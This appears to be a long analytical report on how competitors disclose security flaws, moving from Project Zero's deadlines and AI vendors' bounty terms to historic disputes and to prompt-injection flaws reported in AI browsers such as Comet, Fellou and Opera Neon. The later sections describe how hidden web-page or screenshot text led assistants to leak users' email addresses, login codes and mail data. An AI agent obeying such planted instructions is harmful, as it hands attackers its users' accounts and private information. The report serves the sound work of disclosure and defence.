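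The first argument is weak for AI agents, because the text of an indirect prompt injection is often the whole attack. Project Zero noted that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer those that need little extra work, such as design flaws. It wrote those answers before AI models could turn a hint into a working exploit in under a minute. Silvanovich now accepts that moving to short deadlines immediately could harm users, so the team is shortening them in stages.

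The vendor of a hosted agent has options that most software makers lack. If it can't stop the tent attack by the deadline, it can switch off the agent's access to mail or require the user to approve each message. A few weeks of inconvenience is usually better for users than losing their bank statements to an attacker. A fixed date therefore does less harm to users of hosted agents than to users of software on their own machines, if the vendor is willing to disable a feature it has advertised. A rival finder should test whether these measures work before publishing, even if the result won't change the date.

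Fixed publication dates can also be too late. If a vendor repairs a hosted agent on the second day, its users are protected, but Project Zero will withhold the details for another 88 days under the current rule unless the vendor requests publication. In the meantime, other vendors with the same weakness may learn only the vendor and product from the team's public list, which doesn't tell them what to test. A good rule for hosted agents would probably allow earlier publication once every affected vendor had protected its users.

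### Maintainers' objections to deadlines

The people who repair the flaws complain mainly about the amount of work. FFmpeg is a largely volunteer project that makes software for playing and converting video. *fuzzer and security issues* (Michael, 2025) counted 17 open security flaws from an automated testing service and noted that reports written entirely by Google's AI tool Big Sleep had begun to arrive. The steady flow of reports was one reason a new version of FFmpeg was late.

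The dispute became public over a flaw that Big Sleep found in code for playing the first 10 to 20 frames of a 1995 computer game. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* reports that the maintainers questioned whether trillion-dollar companies should search volunteers' code for flaws without supplying fixes. Google's security team replied that early notice and a 90-day limit speed up repairs and improve accountability, according to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*.

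Other developers object to the secrecy more than to the deadline. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) writes that a private repair is harder than an ordinary one because maintainers can't use their public code repository or automated tests, can't ask the community to review the fix, and have to remember who knows about which flaw. He supports curl's decision to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public and urges other projects to do something similar. He acknowledges that leaving a critical flaw in a public tracker for months might help attackers, and that his expectations about public reporting are speculation.

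Valsorda (2026) goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. When he led security for the Go programming language, he taught new team members that they owed finders a prompt reply, because finders offered rare insight and kept it confidential. Now that maintainers and attackers can both get similar findings from a language model, he thinks the insight and the confidentiality are both worth much less. If many maintainers come to agree, they will have less reason to put a finder's report ahead of other work, with or without a deadline.

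These complaints came before Google and Anthropic shortened their windows. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It promised to include guidance with every report, and a patch where possible. It also offers free code scanning and six months of free access to Claude for eligible maintainers. Project Zero's main concession is the gradual schedule, which it chose after consulting the vendors it reports to most often. Those are likely to be large companies, so Project Zero may not have heard much from volunteers.

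Supplying a patch answers the FFmpeg maintainers' complaint better than free access does because it reduces the work the finder has created, though someone still has to check the patch. Anthropic's deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the company didn't say which deadline does. Maintainers who receive these findings have to check them without knowing how long they have.

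Google has faced the same problem as a recipient of reports. In October 2026, it paused bounty payments for flaws in open-source software because its reviewers couldn't keep up with automated reports, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). If Google's paid staff can't keep up, it is unreasonable to expect a small agent project to. A rival that reports flaws to such a project should supply a tested patch and wait for an answer before sending more.

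### What AI vendors accept from outsiders

The rules so far assume that the vendor has a way to receive reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* tested this in 2025 by looking for the reporting policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. The researchers chose the companies from product lists by the market analyst Gartner, then searched company websites, bounty platforms and search engines for reporting instructions. They found 168 policy documents and used archived copies to trace how the ones that mention AI had changed.

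Ninety-six companies, or 36 percent, had no reporting channel that researchers could find. Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Large agent makers probably do better than these averages, because only 8 percent of AI model providers lacked a channel and about half of all model providers addressed AI specifically. Companies that sell data science platforms did worst, with 68 percent lacking a channel.

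The policies mentioned prompt injection 14 times and accepted reports of it in ten of those cases (71 percent). At most ten of the 264 companies in the study, fewer than 4 percent, therefore expressly invited such reports. Jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to ignore its restrictions, were in scope in three of 11 mentions.

A company whose policy doesn't mention prompt injection may still fix such flaws. The maker of the coding tool Cursor had fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine, although its policy didn't mention AI. The study also had no access to private bounty programmes. Its figures therefore measure how clearly companies invite reports, not how well they respond to them. Unclear policies are still a problem for a rival finder, because the vendor can later accuse the finder of using the wrong channel or testing something off limits.

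Of the vendors that excluded AI flaws, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said finders couldn't reproduce it consistently, and two said they couldn't patch it. Brave, whose engineers found the flaw in Perplexity's Comet, also excluded "issues with models" from its bounty programme, according to the study, though it offered another way to report them. A rival that found a similar flaw in Brave's product might have had trouble getting Brave to recognise it as a vulnerability.

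These exclusions also affect publication. Project Zero said in answers published in 2025 that it makes a report public once a vendor says it won't issue a fix, because the vendor no longer considers the reported issue a security flaw. If a rival adopted the same practice for agents, a vendor that rejects prompt injection reports as expected behaviour would have little basis for demanding that they stay secret.

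### OpenAI's 50 percent requirement

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty that pays for some flaws other programmes exclude (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent, including OpenAI's browser agent, and makes it leak information or do something harmful. To qualify, an attack must work at least half the time.

Requiring a 50 percent success rate keeps reviewers from spending time on attacks they can't repeat, and the replays in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues suggest that successful attacks can meet this threshold. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, since an attack that works one time in ten can still hijack many agents if enough of them read it.

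Results near the threshold also depend on luck. OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many attempts a reviewer makes. If the reviewer makes ten, an attack with a true success rate of 50 percent has a 38 percent chance of working fewer than five times and being rejected. An attack with a true rate of 30 percent has a 15 percent chance of passing. With 100 attempts, the 30 percent attack would almost never pass, but the 50 percent attack would still be rejected nearly half the time.

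The requirement could also encourage incomplete repairs. A filter that reduces an attack's success rate from 60 to 40 percent puts the attack outside the programme but leaves users exposed. OpenAI may well keep working on attacks below the threshold, and it considers some other flaws case by case. Still, a competitor that reports an attack with a 20 percent success rate can't assume that the bounty programme will handle it. When the competitor publishes, it should state the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

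### Confidentiality, safe harbour and permission to test

Bounty programmes usually pay finders only if they follow the vendor's rules on secrecy. In its bounty terms, dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic asks finders not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to anyone else until it confirms in writing that they may. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but the terms set no deadline for this confirmation. By contrast, Anthropic will soon allow 30 days before it publishes serious flaws that it finds in other people's software.

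A company with no fixed duty to consent can delay a rival's report indefinitely, even though the same company wouldn't accept such a delay from an open-source project. Anthropic could remove this inconsistency by applying its own 30- and 45-day limits to the reports it receives. Its terms do promise never to restrict finders from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. A rival that found an attack on Claude could therefore warn other vendors whose agents are vulnerable to the same attack, as long as it didn't mention Claude.

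The terms also include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against finders who act in good faith. In the study of 264 vendors, 67 percent of policies that mentioned AI had such a clause, compared with 18 percent of the others. The protection can be narrow. Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether a finder acted in good faith, and it presumes good faith only if the finder tested its systems for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

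That condition can be a problem for competitors. Anthropic's terms don't explicitly exclude a rival's employees, and the listed restrictions on who may take part concern sanctions. But Brave's engineers found the Comet flaw while comparing Comet with their own planned agent, so their testing had a second purpose. A team that tested Claude this way might fall outside the presumption of good faith even if it reported a flaw promptly. Anthropic could still choose to protect the team, but the team wouldn't know that in advance.

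It is also unclear how the terms apply to a report with a fixed publication date. They require disclosures to be unconditional and forbid threats to disclose a flaw irresponsibly. A polite notice that the finder will publish in 60 days is standard practice, and Anthropic sends similar notices itself, so treating one as a threat would be hard to defend. But a finder who published on day 60 without written confirmation would break the confidentiality rule and could lose the safe harbour.

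Terms of service can also restrict testing. A competitor's employees usually have to accept them before using a hosted agent, and the terms may limit reverse engineering or use by competitors. Anthropic's safe harbour protects against legal action over research that meets its conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that the finder will keep its account. It also can't bind the owners of other websites that an agent visits during a test. OpenAI's bounty programme addresses part of this problem by requiring that tests of agents' connections to outside tools comply with the tool providers' terms. A finder can avoid most of these difficulties by planting its test instructions on a website it owns and using only its own accounts.

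A competitor may be able to test a hosted agent, but the vendor largely decides afterwards whether the test was acceptable. An open-source agent is easier to test, because the competitor can run it on its own machine without attacking anyone else's servers.

OpenAI generally doesn't join other companies' bounty programmes when it reports flaws. This may free it from the programmes' confidentiality conditions, but it may also lose the safe harbour they offer. Other competitors that find flaws have the same choice between legal protection and control over the publication date. Vendors could offer both by authorising competitors to test with dummy accounts and to publish after a stated number of days.

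## Earlier disputes between competing software and chip makers

Software and chip companies were finding flaws in each other's products years before any of them sold AI agents. A few of these cases became public disputes, and both sides explained their actions. Those explanations and the timeline of each case help show whether the finder treated a competitor the way it treated everyone else.

### Google and Microsoft, 2014 to 2017

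In 2014, Google's Project Zero found a flaw in the way Windows sets up a user's files at login. Someone with an ordinary account might have been able to use it to take full control of the computer. The dates below come from eWeek's *Microsoft Blasts Google's Handling of Windows 8.1 Flaw Disclosure* and from the correspondence between Google and Microsoft described in Naked Security's *Microsoft swings punch at Google* (2015).

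| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 October 2014 | Google reports the flaw, with a 90-day deadline |
| November 2014 | Microsoft plans a fix for February and asks for more time; Google refuses |
| December 2014 | Microsoft says it can release the fix in January |
| 11 January 2015 | The deadline passes, and Google's system automatically publishes the flaw with sample attack code |
| 13 January 2015 | Microsoft's scheduled date for the fix |

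Chris Betz, a senior director at Microsoft's security response center, replied in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) on the day Google published the flaw. He conceded that Google had kept to its announced timeline but said the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He didn't think it would be right for Microsoft's researchers to find flaws in competitors' products, press for a fix by a certain date and then publish before one was ready. He also claimed that when finders report flaws privately, attackers exploit almost none of them before a fix comes out. He gave no figures, and attacks on secret flaws are the hardest kind to detect.

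Google had told Microsoft that the deadline was "fixed for all vendors and bug classes", and Google's record supports this. Project Zero's totals imply that it published 35 of its first 204 flaws, or 17 percent, without a fix. Microsoft's flaw was therefore not a rare exception, although the totals don't show how many of the 35 were in competitors' products.

A disclosure deadline can apply to every vendor and still suit the company that set it. SecurityWeek's *Google Discloses New Unpatched Windows 8.1 Privilege Escalation Flaw* (2015) reports that Robert Graham of Errata Security defended Google but also said it was exploiting an "unfair advantage". Google tested its software automatically and could release a new version within 24 hours, so it could easily meet a 90-day limit. Microsoft's process was slower. Graham thought Microsoft's preferred policy, which let the vendor decide when the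 public found out, was even more self-serving. Naked Security pointed out that Google could finish an Android fix in days while many phone owners waited months for it, because phone makers controlled the updates.

A month after the dispute, Google (2015) added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix already scheduled, and stopped publishing on weekends and American public holidays. The Windows flaw would have qualified on both counts, since 11 January was a Sunday and the fix was two days away. Grooten (2015), in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*, considered these reasonable concessions that should prevent similar cases. Microsoft's public complaint thus secured the flexibility that its private requests had not, and the change applied to every vendor. The grace period didn't end the disputes. In February 2018, Google published a flaw in Microsoft's Edge browser after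 Microsoft had missed both the deadline and the extra 14 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Project Zero to Microsoft*.

On 14 September 2017, Microsoft reported a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, along with a working attack. It described the flaw publicly in October, after Google had fixed it, which was consistent with the policy Betz had defended. Google paid Microsoft $15,837 for this and other flaws, and Microsoft planned to give the money to charity.

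But Microsoft also complained that Google had put the repaired source code on a public site before Chrome users received the fix, which could have shown attackers where the flaw was. It said the main version of Chrome "remained vulnerable for nearly a month" (quoted in WinBuzzer, 2017). That figure is doubtful, because SecurityWeek reported that Google had patched Chrome in September, which would be at most 16 days after Microsoft's report. AskWoody's *Microsoft security’s unseemly jab at Google* passed on an account in which the fix reached Chrome three days after the source code became public.

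The complaint about the source code was still reasonable. The same post argued at length that Edge was the more secure browser, so Microsoft advertised its own product without publishing early.

### Google and Epic Games, 2018

In August 2018, Epic Games was about to release its hit game Fortnite for Android phones through an installer on its own website, bypassing Google's Play Store. Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, said that avoiding Google's 30 percent fee was a major reason (Morris, 2018, *‘Fortnite’ for Android Will Skip the Play Store. Should Google Be Worried?*). Google stood to lose revenue, and would lose more if other developers followed, so it would have benefited from any sign that installing games from outside the store was dangerous.

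TechTarget's *Fortnite vulnerability on Android causes disclosure tension* gives the sequence of events from Google's issue tracker. Google reported a flaw in the game's Android installer on 15 August. Epic released a patch on 16 August and asked Google to wait the full 90 days before publishing, to give players time to update. Google didn't answer on the tracker until 24 August, when it noted that the patch had been available for seven days and said it would publish "in line with Google's standard disclosure practices". The next day, Sweeney accused Google of creating an unnecessary risk for users "in order to score cheap PR points" (PocketGamer.biz, 2018).

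Google's rules called for publishing a flaw after 90 days, or one week after a patch became "broadly available", according to Graham Cluley's *Fortnite fury over how Google handled its security hole*. However, HotHardware's *Epic Slams Google For Irresponsible Disclosure Of Active Fortnite Security Flaw* says Google could wait the full 90 days even if a patch was out. If so, Google could have given Epic more time without breaking its rules. In 2015, by contrast, it had no provision for an extension. Google's refusal to give Epic more time looks fair if it also refused other vendors who asked, but there is no public count of such requests. Project Zero's later rules would have given Epic more time. The rules it used from 2021, which allowed 30 days after a fix, would have meant publication on 15 September, and the fixed 90-day window that replaced them in November 2026 would have meant 13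 November.

The two companies also disagreed about how many players were still at risk. Sweeney said that many installations were out of date, and Cluley relays Epic's point that the installer updated only when a player ran it or the game. But *Epic Games Rages Over Google Revealing Fortnite Security Flaw Earlier Than Expected* reports that Sweeney also tweeted that Google had privately said it was monitoring Fortnite installations across Android and saw few that were unpatched. Google apparently had the number that could settle the argument, and publishing it would have let outsiders judge whether a week was enough.

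This dispute could easily arise over a coding agent that people install themselves, though it wouldn't over a hosted agent. A competitor that also runs the app store or operating system might know more than the vendor about how many copies are still vulnerable.

Google's decision to examine Fortnite isn't good evidence of bias, though it may also have had commercial reasons. Android's security staff had an obvious reason to check a very popular game that players install from outside Google's store. In a statement quoted by Packt Hub, Google said it found the flaw during "proactive monitoring for malware". Sweeney called the work an in-depth audit that began immediately after the release, and thanked Google for it.

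### Intel and AMD, 2021 to 2022

A processor saves time by guessing which instructions come next and starting on them early. In the Spectre variant 2 attack, the attacker manipulates the guess so that the processor briefly runs instructions that read secret data. The processor discards the results if the guess was wrong, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory, and the attacker can use them to work out the data.

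AMD's defence made the processor finish its earlier work before it jumped to new instructions, so that it could determine the right destination almost immediately. AMD said in its guidance that the remaining delay was too short to exploit. In *You Cannot Always Win the Race* (2022), the Intel researchers Milburn, Sun and Kawakami showed that this was wrong. They lengthened the delay by running a second program on the same processor core, and read the operating system's protected memory on an AMD chip.

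| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Intel's researchers report the problem to AMD |
| 23 February 2022 | They send AMD a draft of their paper |
| 25 February 2022 | AMD tells Linux developers about a related case that doesn't need the second program |
| 8 March 2022 | Intel's researchers and AMD publish, on the same day as a university team with a new attack on Intel chips |

Intel had a commercial interest in finding flaws in AMD's method, but it also had a technical reason to examine it. A team at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam had found a way around Intel's own defence, and Intel's partners had asked whether AMD's method would be a good substitute.

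The researchers tested the method on six Intel processor designs and four from AMD. On the designs that could run a second program on the same core, their main test read data in up to 99 percent of attempts on Intel's chips and at most 43 percent on AMD's. Publishing these results did Intel little harm, because Intel didn't rely on the method and the only full attack was on an AMD chip. But readers could see that the weakness also affected Intel's chips. A company that tests a competitor's agent could likewise report how its own agent fared against the same attacks.

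AMD's *LFENCE/JMP Mitigation Update for CVE-2017-5715* confirmed the problem, rated it medium severity and recommended a different defence. AMD knew of no attacks. It thanked Intel's researchers by name, and they thanked AMD for its "swift and friendly response". Intel told Tom's Hardware (*Intel Finds Bug in AMD's Spectre Mitigation, AMD Issues Fix*) that it normally released "findings and mitigations together", as it did here. When asked whether it had found other flaws in AMD's processors, Intel gave a general answer about its research, so outsiders can't compare this case with others.

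The main drawback for AMD's users was slower performance. The replacement defence slowed most tests by less than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD CPUs See Less Than 10% Performance Drop From Revised Spectre-v2 Mitigations*, but Wccftech's *AMD Strategy For Spectre V2 Vulnerability Noted As “Inadequate”* (2022) reported a worst case of 54 percent. Intel's chips lost up to 35 percent of their performance after the fix for the university team's attack. Both companies had bad news that week, which left Intel poorly placed to criticise AMD. The university's publication date also gave them a deadline that neither had chosen for its own advantage. An independent team or a coordinator could set a similarly neutral deadline for competing agent makers that share a weakness.

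### Finders who bet on the vendor's share price

An investor can profit from a security flaw by selling a company's shares short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Short sellers have a stronger incentive than most competitors to make a flaw sound alarming, because their profit depends on how far the price falls.

MedSec, a healthcare security firm, studied heart implants from several manufacturers and then approached Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling. On 25 August 2016, Muddy Waters said that devices made by St. Jude Medical had serious flaws and that it had shorted the company's shares. It predicted that St. Jude could lose about half of its revenue for at least two years. The shares fell by as much as 10 percent that day, according to *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (Pressman, 2016),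 and closed down 5 percent, according to *The Big Short* (The Security Ledger, 2016).

St. Jude called the report false and misleading, and sued both firms on 7 September. University of Michigan researchers reviewed the report and concluded that it hadn't proved the flaws existed, according to Pressman's article. In October, the security firm Bishop Fox, working for Muddy Waters's lawyers, found the claims "by and large, accurate", according to Lincoln Daily News.

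Bishop Fox was not neutral, but its team tested the devices as well as reviewing the documents. Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, by a paid member of the team, explains that the implants accepted commands from several feet away if the sender included a three-byte code, and that one universal code worked in place of the calculated ones. In less than three hours, the team altered a St. Jude home monitor, a type that sold on eBay for under $30, and used it to send commands to an implant. MedSec had also shown the team that such commands could trigger electric shocks, but it hadn't found a way to take over patients' monitors through the internet, so a mass attack remained hypothetical.

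The U.S. Food and Drug Administration later issued a recall for many of the devices. The finder's motive had been a poor guide to whether the flaws existed, but a better guide to how the finder would publish them. Muddy Waters published its report before St. Jude had a fix, and the report cited a doctor who was telling patients to unplug their home monitors, which cut off their remote monitoring. The report, as reproduced by Hedge Fund Alpha, disclosed that the doctor sat on MedSec's board.

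CTS Labs, an Israeli security firm, reported 13 flaws to AMD on 12 March 2018 and announced them less than 24 hours later on a website called AMDflaws.com. Within three hours of the announcement, Viceroy Research, a firm known for short selling, published a 25-page report on AMD. If the aim was to push AMD's share price down, it failed. The shares rose that day, according to Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018).

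Muddy Waters had stated its financial interest plainly, but CTS Labs said only that it "may have" an economic interest in the companies it wrote about, in a disclaimer quoted in Wccftech's *Evidence Suggests Report on AMD Security Was Financially Motivated*. Two CTS Labs executives refused to say what kind of customer had commissioned the work when Cutress (2018) interviewed them for *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs*. Readers can't account for a finder's financial bet if they don't know whether the finder has made one, or in which direction.

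These flaws were also real, as AMD confirmed on 20 March. CTS Labs had already paid another security firm, Trail of Bits, to check them. AMD stressed that an attacker would first need administrator access to the machine, and promised fixes within weeks. CTS Labs expected some fixes to take months, and replied that AMD was playing down the danger because the affected security processor was supposed to keep secrets even from administrators.

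CTS Labs had an argument for publishing early. It expected repairs to take as long as a year, so a 90-day deadline would have passed without a fix. It thought customers should know the risk when deciding what to buy, and it withheld the technical details from the public. But it had based its estimate on conversations with people in the chip industry, not with AMD. Cutress noted that outsiders often can't tell what a chip's designer is able to change. CTS Labs could have tested its estimate by asking AMD and waiting only a few weeks for an answer.

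The website's name was also misleading, because some of the flaws were in components from another company, ASMedia. CTS Labs had confirmed the problem on motherboards from at least six manufacturers. Cutress observed that tens of millions of motherboards for Intel processors carried ASMedia chips of this kind.

### Did the finder follow its usual rule?

A finder's motive is hard to establish, but outsiders can often check whether the finder handled a competitor's flaw the same way it handles other flaws. The Chrome case is covered separately because Microsoft, rather than Google, found the flaw.

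| Finder and vendor | Notice before publication | Fix at publication | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google on Microsoft, 2015 | 90 days | Due two days later | Followed |
| Microsoft on Google, 2017 | About five weeks | Released | Followed |
| Google on Epic, 2018 | 9 days | Released 8 days earlier | Followed, though it allowed a longer wait |
| Intel on AMD, 2022 | 14 to 18 weeks | Alternative defence available | Followed, by Intel's description |
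| MedSec on St. Jude, 2016 | None reported | None | None known |
| CTS Labs on AMD, 2018 | Less than a day | None | None; its first public disclosure |

All the competitors followed their own disclosure rules. The two finders that gave the least notice can't be judged this way because neither had a known rule. CTS Labs said it wouldn't call immediate publication the better method in every case.

Passing the test doesn't show that a finder was fair. Microsoft followed its rule in 2017 and still seems to have exaggerated Google's delay. The test also doesn't cover which products a company chooses to search. In *Google Discloses Details of an Unpatched Microsoft Vulnerability* (Schneier on Security, 2017), Schneier supported Google's deadlines but wondered how much competitive pressure its team was under to find embarrassing flaws in competitors' products. Selective targeting is one of the signs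 of bias to expect on economic grounds, and a company could do it for years without missing a deadline.

### Cooperation that doesn't make the news

Five prominent disputes can't show how often competitors treat each other unfairly, because the press rarely covers flaws that two companies fix without a quarrel. Google is also easier to criticise than most finders because it publishes its correspondence with vendors. A company that negotiates by private email may behave worse and attract less attention.

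Even the companies that quarrelled show signs of quieter cooperation. Betz wrote in 2015 that Microsoft's staff found flaws in many companies' products and often received no public credit. Microsoft later rebuilt Edge on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Microsoft's *Making Mojo Exploits More Difficult* describes a new protection for the shared code and acknowledges a Google engineer's research and early versions of it. In 2026, Chromium credited Edge's security team with an image-handling component that now reaches all users of the main version of Chrome.

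The two companies have a strong reason to cooperate on this code, since a repair protects both browsers. Makers of AI agents have less reason to cooperate, because retraining one company's model does not fix another's.

The absence of a public dispute can also mean that one competitor gave another too long to fix a flaw, or found a serious flaw and never reported it. Nobody publishes the total number of reports that competitors exchanged over these years, so the dispute rate is unknown. Five disputes would be 0.5 percent of 1,000 reports but 25 percent of 20.

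## Flaws reported in AI agents by rivals, security firms and independents

Makers of AI agents now have disputes like those Google and Microsoft had, and some are already well documented. Since July 2025, competitors, security companies and independent researchers have all reported flaws in the same few agents, so outsiders can compare how different finders treated the same vendor and how it responded to each.

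### Brave's first report on Comet

Brave reported the flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser on 25 July 2025, the day its engineers found it. When a user asked the browser's assistant to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page could give the assistant new orders. In Brave's demonstration, a comment on Reddit led the assistant to give away the user's email address and a one-time login code, which was enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib give these dates:

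| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the flaw |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that the fix now works |
| 20 August | Brave publishes |
| Later | Brave finds that Perplexity still hasn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and reports it again |

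Brave published after 26 days, sooner than CERT/CC's 45-day target, but coordinated disclosure allows a finder to publish once there is a fix, and Brave believed there was one. However, it had given notice of publication on 11 August, when the latest test in its timeline had found the fix incomplete. The fix passed another test on 13 August. If it had failed, Brave would have had to withdraw its notice or publish an attack that still worked.

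That final test turned out to be misleading. Brave doesn't say how many times it ran the attack, and the fix may have blocked little beyond the wording Brave tested. Brave published without knowing that users were still exposed to attacks of the same kind.

Perplexity's head of communications said that the flaw "is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave "to identify and repair it", according to PPC Land. Brave's dates support the claim that the two companies cooperated, but Brave found the flaw on its own, and its later update contradicts the claim that Perplexity had fixed it. In October, Perplexity's security team acknowledged that prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry".

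Perplexity already knew that Comet was open to this sort of attack, because it had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the browser's AI features before launch. Perplexity released Comet to paying subscribers on 9 July 2025 and made it free to everyone on 2 October. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published on 20 February 2026, describes four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. The audit may well have made Comet safer, but the public had learned of the weakness six months earlier because a competitor went looking for it.

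### Three flaws with one publication date

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, which Brave published on 21 October 2025, described two more flaws. In Comet, when the user took a screenshot and asked about it, the assistant could follow instructions in text too faint for a person to notice. In Fellou, another AI browser, a malicious page could take over the agent as soon as the user asked the agent to open it. Brave had also found a flaw in Opera Neon but left it out because Opera had asked for more time.

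Fellou had 62 days between the report and publication, and Perplexity had 20. Opera says Brave's report of 14 October named 21 October as the publication date, which would have given Opera seven days. Brave apparently chose one date for all three flaws, so the vendor whose flaw it found last got the least time. This explains the differences better than a grudge against any one competitor. It was still a poor way to set a deadline, since Opera's users needed protection as much as Fellou's did.

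OpenAI launched its Atlas browser on the same day. Brave had given Opera the date a week earlier, so unless Brave already knew about OpenAI's plans, it did not choose the date to spoil the launch.

More troubling, Brave's October timeline lists no fix or retest for Comet or Fellou, whereas its August post recorded each fix and retest. Willison wrote in a note on the October post that it was unclear whether either vendor had done anything about the flaws. The timeline shows no reply from Fellou in two months, and a vendor's silence is a widely accepted reason to publish. Silence can't explain the timing for Comet, because Brave sent Perplexity its publication notice the day after reporting the flaw.

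Opera's case went better, but only narrowly. Brave reported the flaw through Opera's public bounty programme, and Opera closed the report three days later as "Not Applicable". Opera says its system rejected the report as a placeholder because it had no written steps to reproduce the attack, though it also says the report contained a detailed demonstration. The security team found the report on 20 October during a routine check of rejected submissions, one day before Brave planned to publish. The team asked Brave to wait and had a fix in production within eleven hours of finding the report. Brave confirmed early the next morning that its attack no longer worked.

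Opera described the flaw publicly on 23 October, and Brave published Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* the week after. Waiting was easy for Brave because Opera Neon was still in early access and had few users to warn. But Brave agreed to a competitor's request to wait, and it published nothing about the flaw for several days after the fix was working.

If Opera had checked its rejected reports two days later, it would have learned of the flaw from Brave's website. A 45-day window would have made the mistake harmless. Project Zero publishes as soon as a vendor declines to fix a flaw. That policy would have been worse here, because Brave would have published on 17 October, before anyone at Opera had read the report.

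The two companies also described the danger differently. Opera rated the flaw low-risk because the attack worked in only 10 percent of its tests and the user first had to visit a malicious page. Brave gave no success rate, warned that a similar attack could expose credit card details, and called the situation "terrifying". Opera emphasized the likelihood of a successful attack and Brave its potential harm. Each chose the measure that suited it, though readers need both to judge the risk.

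### Whether Brave was fair to its competitors

The differences in how Brave treated the vendors partly match how each vendor responded. Opera asked for a delay and got one, while Brave's timelines show no such request from Perplexity or Fellou. Perplexity answered quickly in July, which led Brave to retest and offer further advice. Both a fair finder and a biased one would treat a cooperative vendor this way.

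All three vendors make browsers that compete with Brave's, so readers can't use these reports to compare how Brave treats competitors with how it treats other companies. Brave doesn't mention a standard disclosure window in its posts, so outsiders can't check whether it kept to one.

Brave was open about its own interest. Its first post began with the agent it was developing for its assistant, Leo, and promised in the same paragraph that Leo would have "robust security guardrails", which nobody outside Brave could test at the time. The post about Opera Neon moved from the dangers of AI browsers to praise for Brave as a "user-first, privacy-by-default browser". The flaws are still real, but Brave used them to advertise a product that hadn't faced the same test.

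Brave also named Nanobrowser as one of the agents it examined in July 2025 but did not report the result. The agent may have passed, or Brave may not have tested it thoroughly.

Brave called indirect prompt injection a systemic problem for all AI browsers and said that agentic browsing would remain "inherently dangerous" until browsers in general became much safer. It didn't blame Comet alone, as a company trying to win over Comet's users might have. But doubts about the whole category did Brave little harm in October 2025, because it had no users of its own browsing agent to lose.

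Brave's research on Comet brought the company valuable publicity. Kaul Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* lists coverage by NBC News, CNET, Ars Technica and others. Two of the articles were about Anthropic's launch of an agent for Chrome, so a report about Comet became part of the news about another competitor's product. Brave could expect some publicity whether or not it gave Perplexity a fair amount of time before publishing, so the coverage is weak evidence of its motives.

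### SquareX and the charge of fake research

Security companies had more trouble reporting flaws to Perplexity than Brave did. In late August 2025, LayerX reported an attack on Comet that began with a malicious link and could extract a user's mail and calendar data. LayerX said Perplexity saw "no security impact" and marked the report "not applicable". In October, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) described another way to plant instructions for Comet's assistant. Perplexity raised its classification of that flaw only after ActiveFence had published. This slightly supports Schneier's view that vendors respond to publicity, although Perplexity may have just looked more carefully the second time.

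The angriest dispute was with SquareX, which sells security software for browsers. On 19 November 2025, SquareX announced that Comet contained a hidden way to run programs on the user's computer. Browsers normally prevent this so that a malicious website can't reach the rest of the machine. Comet had two built-in extensions that users couldn't see in its settings or switch off. One could send commands to the computer through an interface based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to other software.

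Only pages on Perplexity's own site could communicate with the extensions. An attacker would therefore need to compromise that site, one of the extensions or the user's connection before using the interface. SquareX ran ransomware on a test machine to demonstrate what such an attacker could do, according to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*.

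Perplexity called SquareX's report of an alleged vulnerability in the Comet browser "fake security research" in a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. It objected that the video showed a person turning on developer mode and installing a malicious extension by hand, which the browser's agent would not do. It also said that users set up local MCP connections themselves and approve the commands. SquareX replied that its researchers never received a request for permission, and that the attack worked on every copy of Comet for Mac and Windows without special configuration.

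SquareX and Perplexity disagree about whether SquareX had reported the flaw. SquareX says it notified Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing. Perplexity says SquareX sent a link to a Google document that Perplexity couldn't open, with no explanation, and never answered its request for access. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"* includes both accounts. Both companies may be telling the truth as they know it, for example if the request for access went to an inbox that nobody read. SquareX had 15 days to send a second message, and Perplexity could have contacted SquareX some other way.

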